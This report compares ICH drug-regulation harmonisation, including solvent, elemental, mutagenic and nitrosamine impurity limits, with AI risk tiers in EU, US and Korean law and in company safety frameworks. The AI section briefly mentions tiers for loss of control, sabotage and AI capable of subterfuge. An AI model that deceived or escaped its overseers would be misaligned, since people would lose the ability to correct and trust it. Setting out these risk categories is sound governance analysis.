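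The FDA found 95% agreement with the EMA on applications from 2017 to 2020 for generic drugs, which copy an existing medicine. The main question for these applications is whether the copy reaches the blood in the same way as the original, which laboratories can measure.

Regulators that accept a common application file can still reach different decisions, as they did on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In 2021 the FDA approved it because it cleared protein plaques from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. The EMA's committee recommended refusal the same year because it saw no established link between clearing the plaques and slowing the disease. Both agencies knew the trial results but disagreed about how much uncertainty to accept for a disease with few treatments.

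### The 2015 reform and the new members

For its first 25 years, the ICH's members came from only three rich regions, though its guidelines affected companies everywhere. Other countries could adopt its standards for free but had no say in what those standards required of their manufacturers. Berman (2012) concluded that members benefited most and that some of the effects harmed non-members, which she attributed to how the ICH was governed. She also found that the standards had generally improved the scientific and regulatory capacity of the countries and companies that adopted them.

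The ICH had let outside regulators observe some meetings since 2004 and join its expert groups since 2011. In October 2015 it set up the Assembly, which other authorities could join. It also promised a wider role for the industries that its guidelines affect, in an announcement reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *ICH announces organisational changes as it marks 25 years of successful harmonisation* (2015). Makers of generic medicines, who had not been part of the founding associations, became members.

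China's regulator joined ICH in 2017. A year later the Assembly elected it to the management committee, together with the regulators of Singapore and South Korea (ICH, 2018). The founders and the two "standing" members, Canada and Switzerland, did not need election. Membership grew from eight at the time of the reform to 18 in June 2021. Nigeria and South Africa became members in November 2025, bringing the total to 25, including industry associations, according to Swissmedic. Pakistan and New Zealand joined as observers in June 2026.

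The ICH asks much more of its members than the United Nations asks of countries that adopt the GHS. The ICH expects an authority to have implemented three guidelines before it joins: Q1 on stability, Q7 on manufacturing active ingredients and E6 on the conduct of clinical trials. The authority then has five years to implement five more, including the Common Technical Document, and should adopt the rest as soon as possible. The ICH calls these groups Tiers 1, 2 and 3, which rank guidelines by priority, not by risk. Members should not add or omit requirements, so the ICH has no equivalent of the GHS building-block rule.

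### Uneven implementation

The ICH pays an outside research centre to check whether authorities implement and adhere to its guidelines. For the 2024 survey, the centre collected answers from 19 authorities and 26 companies. Implementing a guideline usually means publishing it, while adhering to it means applying it consistently in practice.

| Group in the 2024 survey | Guidelines | Result |
|---|---|---|
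| Ten newer members | Tier 2 | 40–100% implemented and followed, depending on the authority |
| Ten newer members | Tier 3 | 5–95% implemented and followed |
| Five founding and standing members | Selected Tier 3 | 86–100% implemented, 28–86% followed |

These figures come from a summary by GMP-Verlag, a publisher for the drug industry. The newer members are catching up. Eglovitch (2024), in *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation*, reports that implementation of the Tier 2 guidelines rose from 47% in 2019 to 64% in 2021 and 73% in 2024, and that Brazil, China and Turkey drove an increase for Tier 3. The averages hide how uneven the group is. Nine of the ten newer members had put at least 80% of the Tier 2 guidelines into practice by 2024, and one of them only 40%. (Those ten would average at least 76%, so the 73% presumably covers a slightly different set.)

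The founders' row is more surprising because, although they had published nearly all the guidelines in question, at least one of the five consistently applied only 28% of them. The guidelines with the weakest results were recent, all finalized in 2022, so the gap may mostly reflect the time it takes to retrain reviewers. Still, a list of which guidelines each authority has adopted overstates how far practice has converged, even among the authorities that wrote them. The EMA reports that the survey found the EU's implementation and adherence adequate.

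Authorities also change the guidelines they adopt. In the 2019 survey, observers such as Malaysia and Russia had changed them the most and the founding and standing members the least, according to RAPS's *ICH Survey Shows Wide Adoption of Guidelines Among Regulators, Industry*. All the authorities considered their own changes justified.

A regulator that is slow to accept a common guideline can hold back companies everywhere. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, asked companies whether they were ready to use Q14, a guideline on developing the laboratory methods that check a medicine's quality. Only a small fraction were ready, and the others gave a lack of acceptance by regulators worldwide as one of their main reasons. A company that sells in 60 countries gains little from a new method that 20 of them will not accept, because it has to keep using the old one for those 20.

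### Did industry lower the standards?

The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed made the best-known case against the ICH in *Progress, Innovation and Regulatory Science in Drug Development* (2002). They studied its toxicology guidelines and argued that regulators and large companies had lowered the standards for testing drugs. They said the two groups justified this by promising patients faster access to innovative medicines, but that the evidence did not support the promise. Companies helped to write the guidelines, and they save money on every test they no longer have to run.

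Nobody disputes that the ICH cut back on testing. Its own anniversary publication lists the cuts as achievements:

- Long-term studies in animals other than rodents, usually dogs, went from 12 months to nine.
- In cancer studies, companies no longer always had to give animals the highest dose they could tolerate. They could stop at a dose that produced 25 times the exposure expected in patients.
- A six-month study in genetically modified mice could replace a two-year study in at least 500 ordinary ones, with less than half the number of animals.
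- The ICH decided that acute toxicity data from two animal species had no regulatory value for medicines. Such data are the basis of the GHS categories for acute toxicity.

The ICH replies that these tests caused suffering and added little information. This is a serious answer for single-dose tests, because drug reviewers learn little from one massive dose that longer studies at several doses don't show better. It is less complete for long-term studies, because nine months of dosing cannot reveal a harm that first appears in the eleventh month. The defence in the anniversary publication comes from people who worked on these guidelines, including a former representative of the American industry association.

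The nine-month figure was a compromise between the United States, which had asked for 12 months, and the EU, which had accepted six. It lowered the US standard and offered the EU a higher one, though the EU went on accepting six-month studies. The GHS negotiators could add categories to avoid reducing anyone's protection, but a test has only one duration, so any agreement below the strictest requirement lowers somebody's standard. Whether this harms patients depends on what studies used to find in the extra months.

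Abraham and Reed's claims about who took part are better supported. Companies were founding members, while patients had no seat of their own. The ICH's founding regulators thought that the World Health Organization could represent patients. The ICH later stopped industry members from chairing working groups in 2010–12, according to a timeline in *Transnational pharmacogovernance*. In 2012 it gave regulators the final say on guidelines, and international patient organisations can now apply to become observers. Companies still help to draft each text and to form the consensus at Step 2a, when a requirement is easiest to remove.

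The ICH has also become more careful about justifying cuts to testing requirements. In 2012 it began to examine whether companies could skip the two-year cancer study in rats for some drugs. Companies predicted the result of each rat study from existing data before the study was complete, and regulators then compared the predictions with the outcomes. The ICH did this for eight or nine years before it proposed relaxing the requirement. Because the predictions could have proved wrong, this was much better evidence than a general appeal to progress. Even so, the resulting guideline, S1B(R1), was among the four that the founding and standing members had implemented and followed least by 2024.

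## Classes built from acceptable exposure: the ICH limits for impurities

Unlike most ICH guidelines, three on impurities, Q3C, Q3D and M7, create shared classes. In these, the members agreed on how to sort unwanted substances, on how much of each a patient may receive, and on what the company should do about it. (A "class" in these guidelines is a grade, like a GHS category.)

### Residual solvents

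Manufacturers use solvents to make drugs and can rarely remove every trace afterwards. The traces do the patient no good, so companies should remove as much as is practical. EMA's *ICH guideline Q3C (R8) on impurities* (2022) sorts 63 solvents into three classes:

| Class | What it covers | Examples | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known or strongly suspected human carcinogens, and environmental hazards | Benzene (2 parts per million), carbon tetrachloride (4) | Avoid them, or stay below the limit if a significant therapeutic advance depends on them |
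| 2 | Solvents that cause cancer in animals without damaging genes, or that cause other serious harm, such as birth defects | Methanol (30 mg a day), chloroform (0.6 mg a day) | Stay below the limit |
| 3 | Solvents of low toxicity | Ethanol, acetone | Nothing further up to 50 mg a day |

These classes are still current. The ICH has since adopted a ninth revision, which only added advice to consider a solvent's volatility when choosing a test method (Eglovitch, 2024, *ICH consults on revised post-approval safety guideline that accounts for digital platforms*).

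The guideline also lists nine solvents, including petroleum ether, for which the experts found no adequate toxicity data. Companies have to provide their own justification for any residue of these solvents. Q3C therefore separates unassessed solvents from harmless ones, whereas a missing GHS label can mean either that a chemical is harmless or that it hasn't been assessed.

The ICH put the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane in Class 1 because it harms the environment, not because of a concern about patients. Its limit is 1,500 parts per million (ppm), 750 times the limit for benzene.

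### Permitted daily exposure

The limit for a Class 2 solvent is its permitted daily exposure (PDE), the largest amount that a patient should take in per day. The experts calculate it from the most relevant animal study:

PDE = (NOEL × 50 kg) ÷ (F1 × F2 × F3 × F4 × F5)

The NOEL, or no-observed-effect level, is the highest daily dose per kilogram of body weight at which the researchers saw no biologically significant increase in any effect. Multiplying it by 50 kg gives a dose for a whole person. The ICH chose a light adult to be cautious, since similar calculations often use 60 or 70 kg. The five factors then lower the dose to allow for what the study could not show:

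- F1 allows for the difference between species. It is 12 for mice, 5 for rats and 2 for dogs, based on how much surface area each animal has for its weight.
- F2 allows for differences between people and is always 10.
- F3 allows for short studies. For rodents it is 1 if the study lasted at least a year, 2 for six months, 5 for three months and 10 for anything shorter.
- F4 allows for severe harm. It is 10, for example, if the solvent caused birth defects at doses that did not make the mothers ill.
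- F5 applies if even the lowest dose had an effect, so that there is no NOEL. The experts then start from that lowest dose and divide by up to 10.

The guideline's example is acetonitrile, which researchers gave to mice for 13 weeks. The NOEL was 50.7 mg per kilogram per day. F1 is 12, F2 is 10, and F3 is 5 because the study was short. F4 is 1 because the researchers saw no severe harm, and F5 is 1 because they found a dose without effects.

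50.7 × 50 ÷ (12 × 10 × 5 × 1 × 1) = 4.22 mg a day

The guideline's table of limits gives a slightly lower figure, 4.1 mg, and this is the one that companies use. To convert it into a concentration, they divide by the amount of medicine that the patient takes:

concentration in ppm = 1,000 × PDE in mg ÷ daily dose in grams

If the dose is unknown, the guideline assumes 10 g a day, which gives a limit of 410 ppm for acetonitrile. An ingredient with less acetonitrile than that is acceptable in any product with a daily dose of up to 10 g.

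A company that knows its product's daily dose can apply the daily limit directly. In another of the guideline's examples, a patient takes 5 g a day of a product that contains acetonitrile at 728 ppm. This is above the 410 ppm limit, but the patient receives only 3.64 mg of acetonitrile a day, so the product complies. If one inactive ingredient contained 2,000 ppm instead of 400, the total would be 5.08 mg and the product would fail. The company would then have to show by testing that processing removes some of the solvent, or reduce it by other means. In exceptional cases, it could argue that the medicine's benefits justify the excess.

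The safety factors are conventions, like the GHS cut-off at 300 mg/kg. If the ICH had set F2 at 5 instead of 10, every limit calculated this way would be twice as high. But because the members agreed on the factors in advance, they argue about which study to use and what it showed instead of bargaining over each solvent.

New evidence can change a limit. In 2002 the ICH revised its limit for tetrahydrofuran after two-year American studies found liver tumours in female mice that had inhaled it. According to the FDA, single-dose data are not enough to support such a revision, so an LD50 cannot set a PDE. Limits can also change because of record-keeping. In 2018 the ICH made what it called a correction to its figure for ethylene glycol, then restored the old figure a year later after searching its archives.

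### Elements

Q3D sorts 24 elements that may contaminate medicines by how toxic they are and how likely they are to be present. It sets separate daily limits for medicines that patients swallow, inject or inhale, according to the trade journal European Pharmaceutical Review. The second revision, which has applied in the EU since September 2022, added limits for medicines used on the skin.

Class 1 consists of arsenic, cadmium, mercury and lead. Manufacturers rarely use them, but they can enter medicines through mined ingredients, so companies have to consider them for every source and every route into the body, as Sigma-Aldrich's *Elemental impurities* explains. Class 2 elements are more toxic by some routes than others. The ICH put the ones fairly likely to turn up in a medicine in Class 2A and the less likely ones in Class 2B. A company has to consider a 2B element only if it adds the element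 on purpose, for example as a catalyst. Class 3 elements have low toxicity when swallowed, but they may matter in an injection or an inhaler.

Two equally toxic metals can be in different classes, 2A and 2B, because one is a common contaminant and the other is not. The GHS has no similar division. The division saves companies from testing for metals that almost certainly aren't there, but it works only because drug makers everywhere use broadly similar materials.

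### Mutagenic impurities

A mutagen changes DNA, and many mutagens cause cancer. Making a drug can leave small amounts of many by-products that nobody has tested for mutagenicity. The ICH M7 guideline therefore has classes for impurities about which little is known.

| Class | What is known about the impurity | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is mutagenic and causes cancer | Stay below a limit specific to the compound |
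| 2 | It is mutagenic, but its potential to cause cancer is unknown | Stay below the general limit |
| 3 | Its structure suggests that it may be mutagenic, but there are no data | Stay below the general limit, or test it on bacteria |
| 4 | It has a suspicious structure, but the drug or a related compound has the same feature and tested negative | Treat it as non-mutagenic |
| 5 | It has no suspicious structure, or enough data show that it is harmless in this respect | Treat it as non-mutagenic |

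Companies usually begin by using computer models to search a molecule for features known to react with DNA. They can then test whether the impurity causes mutations in bacteria. EMA's *ICH M7(R2) questions and answers* states that the bacterial result takes precedence over the computer's prediction. An impurity in Class 3 that tests negative therefore moves to Class 5, and the company does not have to control it as a mutagen.

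The general limit is the threshold of toxicological concern (TTC), a daily intake that is acceptable even for a mutagen whose cancer risk nobody has tested. M7 sets it at 1.5 micrograms (µg). Outsourcing-Pharma's *ICH Draft Guidance Aims to Help Stamp Out Drug Impurities* (2013) reports that the tolerated risk for marketed products is one additional cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime. For early trials, before anyone knows whether the drug works, the draft set the risk at about one in a million.

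The calculation behind the threshold starts from doses of known carcinogens that give tumours to half of test animals, and assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose. If 75 mg a day of a carcinogen would give tumours to half of the people who took it, then 1.5 µg a day, one fifty-thousandth of that dose, would carry a risk of 0.5 ÷ 50,000, or one in 100,000. Most known carcinogens are weaker than this, so an untested mutagen probably carries a lower risk at the same dose. Assuming proportionality is also cautious, because cells can repair some DNA damage.

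Patients may receive more of an impurity per day during shorter treatments. The daily limits in this table come from Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA issues guidance on DNA-mutating pharma impurities* (2015). The last column shows each limit multiplied by the length of the longest treatment it covers, taking a lifetime as 70 years.

| Length of treatment | Limit (µg a day) | Largest total intake |
|---|---|---|
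| Up to 1 month | 120 | 3.6 mg |
| More than 1 month, up to 12 months | 20 | 7.3 mg |
| More than 1 year, up to 10 years | 10 | 36.5 mg |
| More than 10 years, up to a lifetime | 1.5 | 38.3 mg |

The limits are based on the reasoning that cancer risk depends on the total amount a person takes over a lifetime. Ten years at 10 µg a day comes to nearly the same total as 70 years at 1.5 µg. The limits for treatments of up to a year are stricter than this reasoning requires, about ten times stricter for the shortest treatments.

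If good cancer data exist for a compound, M7 uses a limit specific to that compound instead of the general threshold. FDAnews' *ICH guidance details evaluation and control of mutagenic impurities in drugs* gives the example of benzyl chloride, which companies use to make amphetamine-type drugs. Its proposed limit was 41 µg a day, 27 times the general threshold. Doe and colleagues found that the GHS cancer categories lack this kind of distinction by potency.

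### How these classes differ from those of the GHS

The ICH classes depend on who is exposed and how. Ethanol is a highly flammable liquid under the GHS, and a drum of it carries the signal word "Danger". But it is in the mildest class of Q3C because a trace of ethanol in a tablet cannot catch fire and does not harm the patient.

The ICH also agreed on how much risk to tolerate. The GHS cut-off at 300 mg/kg separates "toxic" from "harmful" but does not imply that any number of poisonings is acceptable. The M7 limit is derived from a stated risk of one in 100,000, so a government that wanted one in a million would have to divide the lifetime limit by ten. Any scheme that grades expected harm, as some proposals for AI tiers do, needs a stated level of acceptable risk as well as an estimate of exposure.

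The ICH classes also lead directly to an action, such as avoiding a solvent or testing an impurity. Q3C covers four of the five things an agreement can harmonise: the vocabulary, the criteria, the class of each listed solvent and much of the action that follows from a class. It is loosest on the fifth, the methods for measuring solvents, where companies may use any suitable validated procedure if the official pharmacopoeias don't offer a workable one. An authority can also accept an exception.

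The ICH could agree on all this because it dealt with one kind of product. The dose of a medicine is on its label, so an expert can turn a toxic amount into a concentration without guessing how people will use it. The members' regulators also do the same job. The FDA and the EMA both have to decide whether a tablet is clean enough to sell, whereas OSHA and a transport authority need different things from a classification. It probably helped that nobody wants impurities in the product, although companies care about the cost of removing them.

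The trade-off was a narrow scope. The limit of 8.9 mg a day for toluene does not cover painters who breathe its vapour. Even among medicines, Q3C excludes products in clinical trials, those already on the market when it took effect, and solvents that the manufacturer adds as an ingredient. Companies can argue for higher levels in creams and in treatments of up to 30 days. The guideline covers 63 solvents, while the EU's list of chemicals classified under GHS criteria had more than 4,000 entries in 2018.

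Some details still differ by region, even within that scope. The EU has its own annexes on how companies should specify solvents in active ingredients and finished products, and was consulting on a revision of EMA's *Annexes to ICH Q3C Guideline on impurities* (2026).

### Nitrosamines

The threshold in M7 is too high for a few groups of exceptionally potent mutagens, which the ICH calls the "cohort of concern". One group is the nitrosamines, which can form when nitrogen compounds called amines react with nitrites. In 2018 they were found in sartans, a family of blood pressure medicines, according to EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025). Australia's regulator, the TGA, later issued alerts about medicines including the diabetes drug metformin and the heartburn drug ranitidine (both 2019), the antibiotic rifampicin (2021) and the antidepressant fluoxetine (2023).

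M7 gave regulators little help with nitrosamines at first. It excluded them from its usual limit of 1.5 µg, or 1,500 nanograms (ng), a day but gave no daily limits for them, as RAPS's *ICH announces forthcoming documents on nitrosamine* points out, so regulators had to set their own. This was easiest for small, well-studied nitrosamines such as N-nitrosodiethylamine (NDEA), for which Australia adopted a limit of 26.5 ng a day in 2019.

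Setting limits was much harder for nitrosamines that form from the drug molecule itself, because most had no cancer data. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, the EMA used a default limit of 18 ng a day for these, while the FDA used 26.5 ng. A medicine that gave patients 20 ng of such a nitrosamine a day was acceptable in the United States but over the limit in Europe. Both agencies tolerated a cancer risk of one in 100,000, but they estimated the potency of an untested nitrosamine differently. The FDA assumed it was as potent as NDEA, while the EMA derived its figure from data on the whole group.

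Both defaults were at least 50 times lower than the usual threshold, and they differed from each other by a factor of only about 1.5. A toxicologist would consider that close agreement, but a company with a batch at 20 ng could sell the medicine under one default and would have to recall it under the other.

AgencyIQ's *With all nitrosamines deadlines passed, EMA updates its guidelines* notes that whole families of important drugs, such as beta blockers, contain amines that could form nitrosamines, although the risk to patients was unclear. Applying the strictest of the low default limits to all of them could have removed useful medicines from the market while preventing very few cancers, or none.

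In 2023 the EMA and the FDA both adopted the Carcinogenic Potency Categorization Approach (CPCA), which Kruhlak, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) describe in *Determining recommended acceptable intake limits for N-nitrosamine impurities in pharmaceuticals*. It estimates a nitrosamine's potency from its molecular structure. The assessor scores features near the nitroso group that make the molecule more or less likely to cause cancer, then adds up the scores. According to the FDA, the total determines the potency category, and the category sets a daily limit without further data. The two least potent of the five categories have a limit of 1,500 ng, the same as the ordinary threshold.

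*Established acceptable intake for nitrosamines in medicines* (2025), from Australia's TGA, and Health Canada's *Nitrosamine impurities in medications* now list limits with the CPCA category of each nitrosamine. So the regulators had agreed on categories and how to assign them, mostly by working with one another before the ICH had a text. But they did not agree on every limit. When they adopted the method, the EMA kept its old limit of 18 ng for the most potent category, and the FDA kept its limit of 26.5 ng.

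The ICH is writing an addendum to M7 on nitrosamines. Its October 2024 work plan, which a user posted on a US Pharmacopeia forum in *ICH M7 & Nitrosamines Impurities*, gave May 2028 as the expected adoption date, ten years after nitrosamines were found in sartans. According to Yosukemino's forum post *Addendum to ICH M7 on Risk Assessment and Control of N-Nitrosamine Impurities*, the 2025 concept paper lists questions the members still have to settle, including how to run the bacterial test for nitrosamines, what to do when one medicine contains several of them, and when to allow higher limits for short treatments. One commenter on the post considered the schedule too slow, because the current limits had threatened access to several life-saving drugs.

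The EU has allowed higher limits for short treatments without waiting for the ICH. In June 2025 its nitrosamine group treated these limits as temporary and recommended deciding case by case whether to extend them beyond three years, according to EMA's *Final highlights 13th NIOG meeting June 2025* (2025). By November 2026 the EU had made them permanent for treatments of less than ten years, according to Europa Press' *La AEMPS informa de las nuevas recomendaciones europeas* (2026). If the EU scales the limits in the same proportions as M7, a nitrosamine with a lifetime limit of 18 ng a day could reach 120 ng a day in a medicine that patients take for five years. For longer treatments, companies can under certain conditions take seven years instead of three to fix the problem. Until the ICH adopts its addendum, other members can accept the European approach or keep their own.

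## What AI risk tiers classify and where they disagree

Whereas the ICH impurity classes all cover trace impurities in medicines, the AI tier systems published by December 2026 classify different things. Some laws grade the uses of AI, others single out certain models or the companies that build them, and leading developers grade the dangerous abilities of their own models.

### Tiers for uses

An AI model is the file that training produces. An AI system is a product built around a model, with its own instructions, tools and interface. One model can run in thousands of systems.

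The EU's AI Act mostly grades systems by purpose. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It lists others as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and policing, along with AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. Suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage the risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Suppliers of chatbots have a lighter duty to tell users they are dealing with a machine, and most other uses carry no special duties.

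The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports.

These tiers depend on a list of uses, so nobody can find a model's tier by testing it. One customer may use a model to rank job applicants, which is high-risk, while another uses the same model to write product descriptions, which is not.

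South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a similar list of "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. China has no single AI law with tiers, but its rules require a security assessment and registration for public AI services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee also published a non-binding framework that grades AI by where people use it, how capable it is and how widely it is used. A chatbot could move up a grade just by gaining users. Wider use is a form of exposure, which the GHS does not consider when it classifies chemicals.

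### Computing power as a cut-off

The EU has a separate tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. Engineers usually estimate the number with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 250 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2.5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, three times the EU's cut-off. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

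California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and reserves its main duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to bring it close to California's law, with the same two cut-offs. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. South Korea also uses the 10²⁶ figure, as one of several conditions for safety duties that are separate from its list of uses.

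Computing power is easy to count, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it measures capability only indirectly, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. The EU partly allows for this by basing the Act's classification on "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model is above 10²⁵ operations can argue that it lacks these capabilities, and the European Commission can add a model that falls below that figure. California's law has no such correction, so it doesn't cover a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, even if the model is dangerous.

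The EU's definition also makes the tier relative to other models, so a model could in principle drop out of it because competitors had overtaken it. A chemical's toxicity does not depend on how toxic other chemicals are.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference written mostly by researchers in Beijing, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no threshold for parameters or computing power. Under this definition, the boundary also shifts with a model's tools, permissions and operating environment. This fits the technology better than a fixed threshold, but a company can't look up whether it is covered.

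### Laws that leave the tiers to developers

The EU and California decide which models their laws cover but let developers define the levels of danger. The clearest rules for doing so are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the relevant measure. For each systemic risk, a developer that signs must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer may also use other criteria, such as estimates of risk, to define the tiers.

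The code also names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the AI; and harmful manipulation. These correspond to hazard classes in the GHS, but each company writes its own categories and cut-offs for them, whereas the GHS's building-block rule makes the classes optional and fixes the cut-offs.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers companies an example of a measurable tier. Its cyber tier begins where an AI can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR stresses that the code does not prescribe this definition, so another signatory could choose four hours, or a different kind of test, and comply equally well.

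SB 53 is looser still. A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The law does define the harm to consider. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), California and New York are concerned with risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Two companies can accept that definition and still disagree about which capabilities make such an event likely.

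AI companies wrote their risk tiers before any legislature required them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Those laws mostly required the companies to continue writing tiers.

### What twelve company policies have in common

METR compared the safety policies of twelve developers in December 2025 and counted how many contained each of nine elements.

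| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model's parameters ("weights") against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
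| An intention to draw out the model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |

Companies agree least on the elements that would make their tiers comparable. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds. Magic and xAI had thresholds but did not say they would try to draw out everything a model can do before checking it against them, so an unskilled tester could leave a dangerous model in a low tier.

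The count also shows only whether an element is present. Microsoft and OpenAI both rate a model "High" for biological and chemical weapons if it gives meaningful help with a known weapon to someone with basic scientific training. But if the model significantly lowers the barriers for a person with little skill, Microsoft rates it "Critical". OpenAI reserves "Critical" for highly dangerous new threats and for models that can complete the whole process without people. A customer comparing the two labels could conclude that Microsoft's model is more dangerous when both have the same ability. The GHS restricts renumbering to prevent this kind of confusion.

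The companies also track different risks. Google DeepMind's list includes harmful manipulation, while OpenAI decided in 2025 to handle persuasion outside its framework. NVIDIA and Cohere include unlawful discrimination, which most of the others leave to separate policies. With the GHS, a reader can compare the classes a country has selected with the full list. AI's closest equivalent to that list is the four risks in the EU's code, which binds only those who sign it.

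### Three frameworks side by side

Among the leading developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have the most detailed tiers. Anterola and colleagues compared them in July 2026, but two of the three documents they quoted already had newer versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but the company still applied the old thresholds in September.

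| Risk | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold in this policy | One critical level: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | High: removes bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
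| Biological and chemical weapons | Known weapons: significant help for people with basic technical training. Novel weapons: replaces the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need | Tracked level: material risk of significant harm. Critical level: added expected harm at severe scale | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or needs no people at all |
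| Automated AI research | Could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Acceleration: progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: could replace any AI research team at Google at a similar cost | High: like giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research, or progress about five times as fast as in 2024 |

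In the newer versions, Google DeepMind kept its wording on cyberattacks, and Anthropic still has no threshold for them. Anthropic's 2025 policy mentioned cyberattacks but left the threshold undecided, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Google DeepMind's main addition is a set of "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe, similar to the milder categories in a GHS class.

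Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. It sets tiers for cyberattacks, for nuclear, biological and similar weapons, and for sabotage and loss of control. The framework is separate from Anthropic's better-known voluntary policy, so a model may have a cyber tier for legal purposes and none under that policy, much as two American agencies can classify the same pesticide differently.

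For biological weapons, all three companies ask how much a model adds to what people could do without it, but they use different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic gives a world with the best models of 2023 as an example baseline. Testing against an older baseline will tend to show a larger effect, even with the same testers and model.

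The thresholds for automated research are even harder to compare, because each company measures its models against its own workforce. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace its own researchers, Google DeepMind asks about teams at Google, and OpenAI asks about its own staff. The same model could reach the threshold at a company whose research is routine but not at one whose researchers do more original work.

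Anthropic's alternative test is whether the pace of progress has doubled. In the worked example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold combined gain (3 × 3). Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress stayed constant, even if it estimated that progress would have been far slower without AI. The result therefore depends on what else is happening in the industry, unlike GHS classification, which is based on a chemical's intrinsic properties.

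In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling that out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that has some capacity for subterfuge and that people rely on heavily and give extensive access to sensitive assets. An identical copy that nobody relied on would be below the threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is difficult to divide model from system sharply because what a frontier model can do depends on its context, prompts and connected tools. A company therefore has to decide which tools to give a model before classifying it.

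### What follows from a tier

Google DeepMind recommends a level of protection against theft for each critical level. On a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, it recommends slightly above the second level for cyberattacks and weapons, the third for accelerated AI research and the fourth for fully automated research. Before releasing a model at a critical level, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It may consider whether competitors already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, so two models in the same tier can be treated differently depending on when they are released.

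Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Until 2026, its policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. The current version commits it to delaying a highly capable model in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all relevant competitors have strong safety measures. METR counted the older version among eight policies with conditions for halting development.

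OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and also during development if the model is at the Critical level. It had not specified the safeguards for Critical models when it adopted this rule in 2025, as ailabwatch pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had to settle them in 2026, when a model called Astra approached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

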